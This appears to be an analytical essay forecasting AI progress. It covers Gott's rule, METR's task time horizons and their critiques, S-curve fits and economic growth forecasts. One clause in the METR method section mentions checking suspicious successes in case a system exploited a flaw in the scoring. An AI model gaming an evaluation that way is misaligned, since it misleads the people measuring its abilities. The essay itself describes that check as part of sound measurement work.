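A forecaster who doesn't know what drives a trend, or what will stop it, usually still knows how long it has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that this is enough for a rough forecast. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life. If so, there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of its life. The Wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that half and a third of its age at the end. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes the resulting forecast of a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after Gott's visit, within that range.

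Gott (1993) turned this into a general rule. Suppose a process is t years old. It will last at least s more years only if no more than a fraction t/(t + s) of its life has passed. For an observer who arrives at a random moment, the chance of that is also t/(t + s), so the chance that the process ends within s years is

s/(t + s)

The process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again, and a 95% chance of lasting for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

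This pattern is also called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians were said to discuss how long careers would last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains how it can arise even when nothing becomes more durable with age. Suppose half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance. A new trend of unknown type has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. After five years, almost all of the fragile trends have ended, so 96% of the survivors are the durable type, and a survivor's chance of ending in the next year is under 7%.

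### A seven-year-old trend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to AI in 2026 for readers who distrust explicit models of its progress. Most people date the era of ever larger models from 2019, so the trend was seven years old. The rule puts its chance of ending within two more years at 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average". Seven years is the median of the distribution that gives 22%, but the mean is infinite because very long lives are too likely. For example, the distribution gives the trend a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the age of 7,000 years.

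Ord shows that the mean and median remaining life can't both equal the present age. Under a more general version of the rule, the chance that a trend of age t lasts s more years is (t/(t + s))^α, where a smaller α means a longer life. The forecast for a seven-year-old trend depends heavily on the choice of α.

| α | Ends within two years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
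| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| 1 (Gott's rule) | 22% | 7 years | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | Infinite |

The last row describes a process whose health drifts up and down at random until it falls below some minimum, a mechanism that the writer Nassim Taleb proposed.

Alexander uses the rule to shift the burden of proof to people who say that AI will level off before it reaches some dangerous level. He argues that they should either present a model of what drives AI progress, with figures for things like data centres and algorithms, or explain why they don't expect the trend to last about as long again. That is a fair demand of anyone whose whole argument is that every exponential ends eventually. But the rule is just as much a problem for people who are sure the trend will continue. It gives the trend a 70% chance of lasting long enough to reach the dangerous level if that level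 is three years away at the current pace, and a 41% chance if it is ten years away.

### When the clock starts

The answer also depends on when the trend began, and AI has several plausible starting dates.

| Start | Event | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Earliest system in Sevilla and colleagues' data on training compute | 74 | 3% | 2100 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
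| 2019 | Start of the era of ever larger models | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | Faster rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index | 2 | 50% | 2028 |
| 2025 | Acceleration at Anthropic | 1 | 67% | 2027 |

These figures describe different events, so they don't necessarily conflict. The fast phase that began in 2024 could end in 2028 while the slower growth since 2012 continues. A phase can also end because growth speeds up, so none of these percentages is the chance of a slowdown.

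Alexander's wording favours the late dates, since it measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape. But noisy data nearly always contain a recent bend, so a forecaster who follows that advice strictly will keep predicting that the trend is about to change, much as S-curves fitted to early data keep putting the inflection point in the present.

### Years or doublings

A trend's age can also be counted in doublings, which changes the forecast only if the growth rate has changed. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, or 33 times. If it has doubled every six months since then, that adds 32 more doublings. The trend is 74 years old, so counting in years gives a median of 74 more years. Counting in doublings gives a median of 65 more doublings, which would take only about 32 years at the present rate.

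The choice between years and doublings also matters when a forecaster compares one trend with others. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides two million years of world economic output into periods of hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, so the periods differed greatly in length, but in each one output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or eight to nine doublings. The steep phases of chip components, airspeed, clock speed and fusion lasted between 16 and 71 years, or between 6 and 16 doublings. The range is somewhat narrower in doublings, though four famous examples are weak evidence. Training compute has doubled 32 times since 2010, which makes it a very old trend compared with either Hanson's periods or these four technologies. However, compute is an input, and it is usually easier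 to buy more of an input than to get more out of the same amount.

*Greatest Lower Bound for AGI*, a forum post, combines Gott's reasoning with exponential growth to get a date of around 2030 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). One objection in the discussion is that the same argument would give nearly the same date for any event that people began waiting for in the last century.

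### Old dogs and new presidents

The physicist Carlton Caves criticised Gott's rule in 2000 and again in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that an observer who finds a process under way, without knowing its age, has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. Once the observer learns the age, that no longer follows. Half the crowd at a baseball game may be in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120.

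Caves argues that the correct method is to start with one's prior beliefs about total lifetimes and rule out any lifetime shorter than the present age. This gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Someone with that prior has no idea whether such processes typically last seconds or centuries. Caves therefore accepts the rule only for processes with no identifiable time scale.

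In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in the physics department. For each of the six that were more than ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its current age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

Gott (2007) replies in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the rule should work for a dog picked at random. The rule has passed tests of that kind. On the day the 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. According to Ord, 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their 95% ranges. The ranges also held for about 94% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared.

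These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom. Ord also proves that if someone guesses, in every year of every person's life, that the person's remaining life will equal their current age, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of deaths. The rule is right as often as claimed across a random sample, but it can still be badly wrong about individual cases.

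Gott agrees that better information should replace the rule, and gives the example of Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the paper came out. From that figure alone, the rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the Constitution's term limits and election dates narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out.

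AI looks more like Clinton's presidency than like an unexplained geyser. Forecasters know roughly how long a power station takes to build and how much money companies can raise, which gives them time scales of the kind Caves had in mind. These time scales don't determine when AI progress will slow, but they make a 39-fold range hard to justify.

Limits of this kind can also weaken the link between a trend's age and its remaining life. When a quantity grows exponentially, each doubling uses about as much of a finite resource as all earlier doublings combined, so the risk of hitting a limit may climb steeply. Ord finds that the Lindy effect still holds if a trend's yearly risk of ending rises as a power of time, such as time squared, but not if the risk rises exponentially.

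Monton and Kierland argue in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that in many cases we should expect an older process to last longer than a younger one, even if Gott's exact formula doesn't apply. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, though not in proportion to how long each has been married. People past infancy are an exception, since their expected remaining life shrinks as they age.

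A forecaster would need data on similar trends to know whether AI trends behave more like marriages or people, but it isn't obvious which trends are similar. Candidates include computer hardware, general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and investment booms. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to Gott that biologists who lack data on how long species last should collect it. Monton and Kierland answer that data can be hard to get, and that people may use Gott's rule in the meantime. Their answer applies fairly well to steep technology trends, which have no known base rate.

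### Why people look at a trend

Gott's argument also requires the observer to arrive at a random moment. He warns against using the rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. AI forecasters didn't arrive at random either. They study the trend because it is striking.

This could bias the forecast in either direction. If people notice a trend as soon as it becomes steep, they see it near its start, as wedding guests see a marriage, and the rule will underestimate how long it has left. If a trend attracts most attention when it is growing fastest, near the inflection point of an S-curve, the rule may overestimate how long it has left.

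Monton and Kierland partly defend the rule. They imagine a park ranger taking a visitor to see a geyser at the one moment when it shoots purple liquid. The moment is special, but the visitor doesn't know whether purple comes early or late, so the geyser's age is still informative about how long it will last. Someone equally unsure whether striking trends are usually young or old can still use the rule as a rough guide. But a trend has to last for some years before anyone can call it a trend, so the uncertainty is never complete.

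### When an old trend meets a young one

The rule is most tempting when two trends can't both continue. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, US income per person has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. If AI comes to do most work, and AI systems keep improving and multiplying much faster than 2% a year, it is hard to see how output growth could stay at that rate.

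Under the rule, a 150-year-old trend has a 6% chance of ending within ten years, while a seven-year-old trend has a 59% chance. If the two were independent, the older one would have about an 11% chance of ending first. But they are not independent, because AI is the proposed reason for the older trend to end. No machine could do most human work during those 150 years, so the steady growth is weak evidence about what would happen if one could.

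Even the shape of the old trend is in dispute. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that, across many countries and periods, productivity grows by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If so, the percentage growth rate should tend to fall as productivity rises.

Economists expect AI to advance, but they mostly forecast that economic growth will stay near its past trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists still forecast only 3.5%. The experts disagreed more about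 how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

Some of the economists' reasons are themselves extrapolations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

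Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a reason based on a model rather than precedent. In the model, production needs many different tasks, and none can fully replace another, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. Suppose output is 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀), where Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the amounts of ten tasks. If each amount is 1, output is 0.1. If machines supply five tasks without limit and the other five stay at 1, output only doubles, to 0.2. With nine tasks unlimited, it reaches 1. Output becomes unlimited only when machines supply the tenth task without limit too.

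Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks "weak links". When they let automation continue at its historical pace, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The 2% trend therefore doesn't continue indefinitely even in their model.

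People who expect AI's trend to win usually dispute the assumption that weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that companies would have a huge incentive to direct research at the tasks slowing production, whereas in the model new ideas improve all tasks together. The model also doesn't treat AI workers as a separate category, though companies could multiply them much faster than people. It relies on decades of data, so the last few years carry little weight. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

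Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase in the growth rate, because growth has sped up greatly over the centuries. It also describes a feedback loop in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The supply of workers limits that loop today, but it would not if machines could do the work.

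The resulting forecasts differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds published estimates that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. Its forecast is higher mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner. An economy growing 30% a year becomes twenty times larger in about eleven years, while one growing 2% a year takes about 150.

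## Has the measured growth in AI capability stayed exponential?

Forecasts based on inputs or on a trend's age are only useful if someone can measure what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a percentage score, it has no built-in ceiling, because tasks can be any length. METR's estimates have risen from two seconds for a model released in 2019 to at least 16 hours for one it measured in May 2026.

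### How METR calculates a time horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR publishes its results and explains the method on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
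2. The AI system attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes, in case the system exploited a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and some of the longest are research problems that METR designed to take an expert about eight hours.

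The curve in the third step is logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer and implies nothing about whether progress over time will level off. If p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable system has a higher a, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

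METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. Its slope, b, is about 0.4, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

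| Task length | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Success declines so gradually as tasks get longer that the horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

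A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. The systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

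There is still good reason to expect task length to matter. In its March 2025 post announcing the paper, METR wrote that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. If a system had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, halving that chance would double its time horizon, so a steady percentage fall in the error rate would produce exponential growth. The data only partly fit this explanation. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 93 minutes instead of 27, so some short tasks must be hard for AI for reasons other than their length.

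### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. Most of the later figures appear in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
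| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of measurement) | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew more than 20,000-fold in the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every six months. Growth also sped up, from a doubling about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to one about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

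METR calculates its doubling times by fitting a line to the logarithms of the time horizons of all the record-setting models, and the results depend on the period and the set of tasks.

| Estimate | Period or tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
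| November 2026 | With longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR removed 15 flawed tasks and added 73, raising the total from 170 to 228 and roughly doubling the number that take a person at least eight hours. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models, so the unchanged figure is a weaker check than it seems.

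In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Revisions like these are normal for a new measure, but they mean that a change of a month or so in the doubling time could come from METR's methods rather than from AI progress.

The estimates for the newest models are especially uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the newest models failed. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the lengths of the others.

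This uncertainty matters much more over a few months than over several years. GPT-5.2, released two months before Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon half as long, at about six hours. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this apparent leap was real. But if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was anywhere between 5 and 66 hours, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be between 3.5 and 5.6 months, which is fast growth either way.

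Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours and notes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the January tasks. The benchmark had in effect saturated, although the scale itself has no maximum. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR had already explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it needed to build much longer ones.

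Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. They found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about half the seven months that METR first reported in 2025 but longer than the 89 days it estimated in January for the period from 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The longer doubling time is weak evidence that this slowdown has begun, because the 3.6-month and 89-day estimates come from different tasks.

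### An S-curve through the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their best-fitting logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

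The single S-curve fit uses a different measure of error from METR's. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so an estimate that is double the measured value counts the same for every model. The S-curve fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of four seconds instead of two, and gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon 10% above its measured 173 minutes. The second error is about 17 minutes, and its square is roughly 270,000 times that of the first. On METR's scale, the GPT-2 error would count about 50 times as much as the other.

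Measuring squared error in minutes or hours therefore makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models. Those models came out within about a year of each other, and over so short a time their horizons rose in a nearly straight line on a linear scale. An S-curve fits them well because its middle is also nearly straight. The previous six years, when the horizon grew from seconds to more than half an hour, barely affect the result.

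The researchers also tried a model with two sources of progress. One is the base model, which developers train on large amounts of text, and the other is the later training that teaches it to reason. The time horizon is proportional to

base × (1 + c × reasoning)

where c sets how much reasoning can add. For models without reasoning, the second term in the brackets is zero. If both abilities follow S-curves, the best fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

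Their theorem describes what happens when several S-curves multiply. Take k technologies, each following the logistic curve σ with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are s units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − s) × σ(x − 2s) × … × σ(x − ks)

Early on, each technology grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, so the product of k technologies grows by e^k. Each time a technology passes its inflection point, one factor of e drops out. With three technologies, the growth per unit of time falls roughly from a factor of e^3 to e^2, then to e, and finally to 1, which is no growth.

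| Period | Technologies still growing | Growth of the product per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first inflection point | 3 | 20-fold |
| Between the first and second | 2 | 7.4-fold |
| Between the second and third | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| After the third | 0 | Levels off |

The theorem puts exact bounds on this pattern when s is at least 2. For example, after the last inflection point, the product always lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

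The theorem is mathematically sound, but it fits METR's data less well than the paper suggests. In the theorem, growth is fastest at the beginning and slows at every inflection point, whereas METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before. The two-part model can speed up because of the 1 inside its brackets, which the theorem leaves out. While reasoning is weak, the bracketed term stays close to 1 and only base ability matters. Growth accelerates once reasoning is strong enough to raise that term.

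The levelling off also follows from the assumption that the list of technologies is finite. Long trends such as Moore's Law often consist of several S-curves, and they last as long as new methods keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept this and write that the main question is whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, which they say can be answered only with knowledge of the field.

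Their comparison of the curves is also hard to interpret. They scored each one by its mean squared error, here in square minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

Of these five, only the single S-curve was fitted to minimize this score. The model in the last row combines two exponentials, which reduce to one when c is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's exponential and scored 340. It scored more than eight times worse because the researchers had fitted it to a different target, the chance of success on each task. A low score in the table is therefore poor evidence about the true shape of the trend.

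Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted using different criteria and scored on the same data used to fit them, and they note that their own models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule it out. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they didn't offer the S-curve as a rigorous forecast.

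Results from later models test the curves better than any score does. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which the single S-curve places around June 2025. The leading models at that time had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours in METR's original estimates, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, and the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours.

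The two-part model held up only slightly longer. If the horizon had doubled every seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have reached about six hours by July 2026, which is roughly where the model and METR's old trend diverge. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably already at twice that length in February. Growth had sped up, so both curves were too low.

METR responds to such proposals by arguing that a logistic curve fits poorly when growth shows no sign of slowing, and that early data can't determine the curve's ceiling. S-curves fitted early tend to place the inflection point in the present, so one fitted to today's data might well put it in 2026.

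### What a doubling is worth

A straight line on METR's chart would mean that AI improves by equal steps only if every tenfold increase in task length added the same amount of difficulty for AI. In October 2026, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between the logarithm of task length and difficulty with a flexible curve whose shape they estimated from the data.

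The curve is nearly straight, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A typical half-hour task is barely harder for AI than a typical two-minute one. A system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest, repeating this until they had held out every family once. Their models predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

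Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's general ability across all the tasks, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly. This suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2023 and 2024 came from the models and not the tasks, even though the leading models crossed the flat stretch in the same period, between GPT-4 and o1. METR's straight line is based on a system's results at every task length, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. The chart therefore seems to be a fairly good record of ability on METR's tasks, although its labels in minutes are inaccurate in places.

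Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. Neither their calculation nor METR's uses release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. Their warning is about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length beyond a day or so. If difficulty levels off again there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while the systems keep getting better. METR's extension to longer tasks in November makes this a practical concern.

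The human completion times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

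Measurement errors tend to affect growth rates less than levels. If METR's contractors are all twice as slow as a typical professional, every task looks twice as long and every horizon doubles, but the doubling time is unchanged. An error changes the doubling time only if it distorts the length of long tasks by a different factor than short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without more data from METR.

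In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis raises the broader objection that no measure of AI has equal units, the way each degree on a thermometer marks the same amount of warming. He concludes that nobody can establish whether capability itself is growing exponentially, because the answer depends on how the chosen measure stretches or squeezes the underlying ability. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims that AI progress is slowing. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something narrower, such as when a system will complete half of a given set of month-long tasks.

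### Benchmark tasks and real jobs

Most people who cite the time horizon want to know how AI performs on work outside the benchmark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon provides almost no information about that. He writes that METR's tasks are artificial and that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group drawn from the researchers' own circles.

METR itself had listed many of the differences between its tasks and real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR also says its contractors probably take longer than a professional would in their own job, because they start each task without any background. It compares them to new hires or freelancers. An eight-hour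 horizon therefore doesn't mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

These are strong objections to reading the horizon as a literal number of working hours, but weaker objections to the growth rate. If real work were always ten times harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, horizons on real work would be a tenth as long but would double just as often. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would lag behind the benchmark by about a year. Witkin's conclusion would follow only if the two horizons were growing at very different rates or were unrelated.

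METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference between two fields is 6.6 doublings, or two years of growth at the current pace. In some fields, though, the length of a task hardly predicts whether AI can do it, so a time horizon means little there, whatever its growth rate. As evidence, Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own tests of video understanding and work by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of jobs.

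Progress may also be fastest where benchmarks are easiest to build. Developers can use reinforcement learning most readily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR needs the same kind of task for its scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic also rests on well-specified tests.

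### Records from inside AI companies

Companies that use AI agents for their own research can record how often the agents succeed at work that somebody needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents did on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it did between the two October figures, the doubling time is about three months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

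This calculation is rough because it uses only four numbers, and researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Still, it gives no sign that progress was much slower on real research tasks than on the benchmark. It does suggest that the horizon itself was shorter on real tasks. OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about two hours in October by this calculation, while METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

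Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so agents often need close supervision.

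In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google. He estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then extrapolates a benchmark horizon for the same models from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons.

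Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the link between index points and horizons still holds for models that METR's older tasks could not measure.

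The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. If unclear instructions or broken tools lowered the success rate by ten percentage points on tasks of every length, that would halve the 50% horizon on the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its value. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions.

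Naam's more important claim is that the two horizons grew at different rates. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If both horizons had grown equally fast, a 33-fold gap would matter little to a long-range forecast, because it is only five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. The slow growth conflicts with the rapid growth in the success rates for longer tasks. One possible explanation is that agents are getting better at long tasks they used to fail while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. That progress may be enough for an employer who can check the results and try again, but Naam's measure is more relevant to one who needs reliable work without supervision.

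### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included some tasks without clear right answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long been sceptical of forecasts of rapid change, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

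Both tasks bear on whether AI can speed up its own development, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and write the code to answer them. But the models produced no useful designs, and a score of zero doesn't show how close they came or how fast they are improving.

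## How well have people forecast AI progress?

The best-known failed forecasts about AI predicted too much progress too soon. Since 2021, however, forecasts of AI systems' scores on particular tests have more often been too low.

### Forecasts of whole jobs

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

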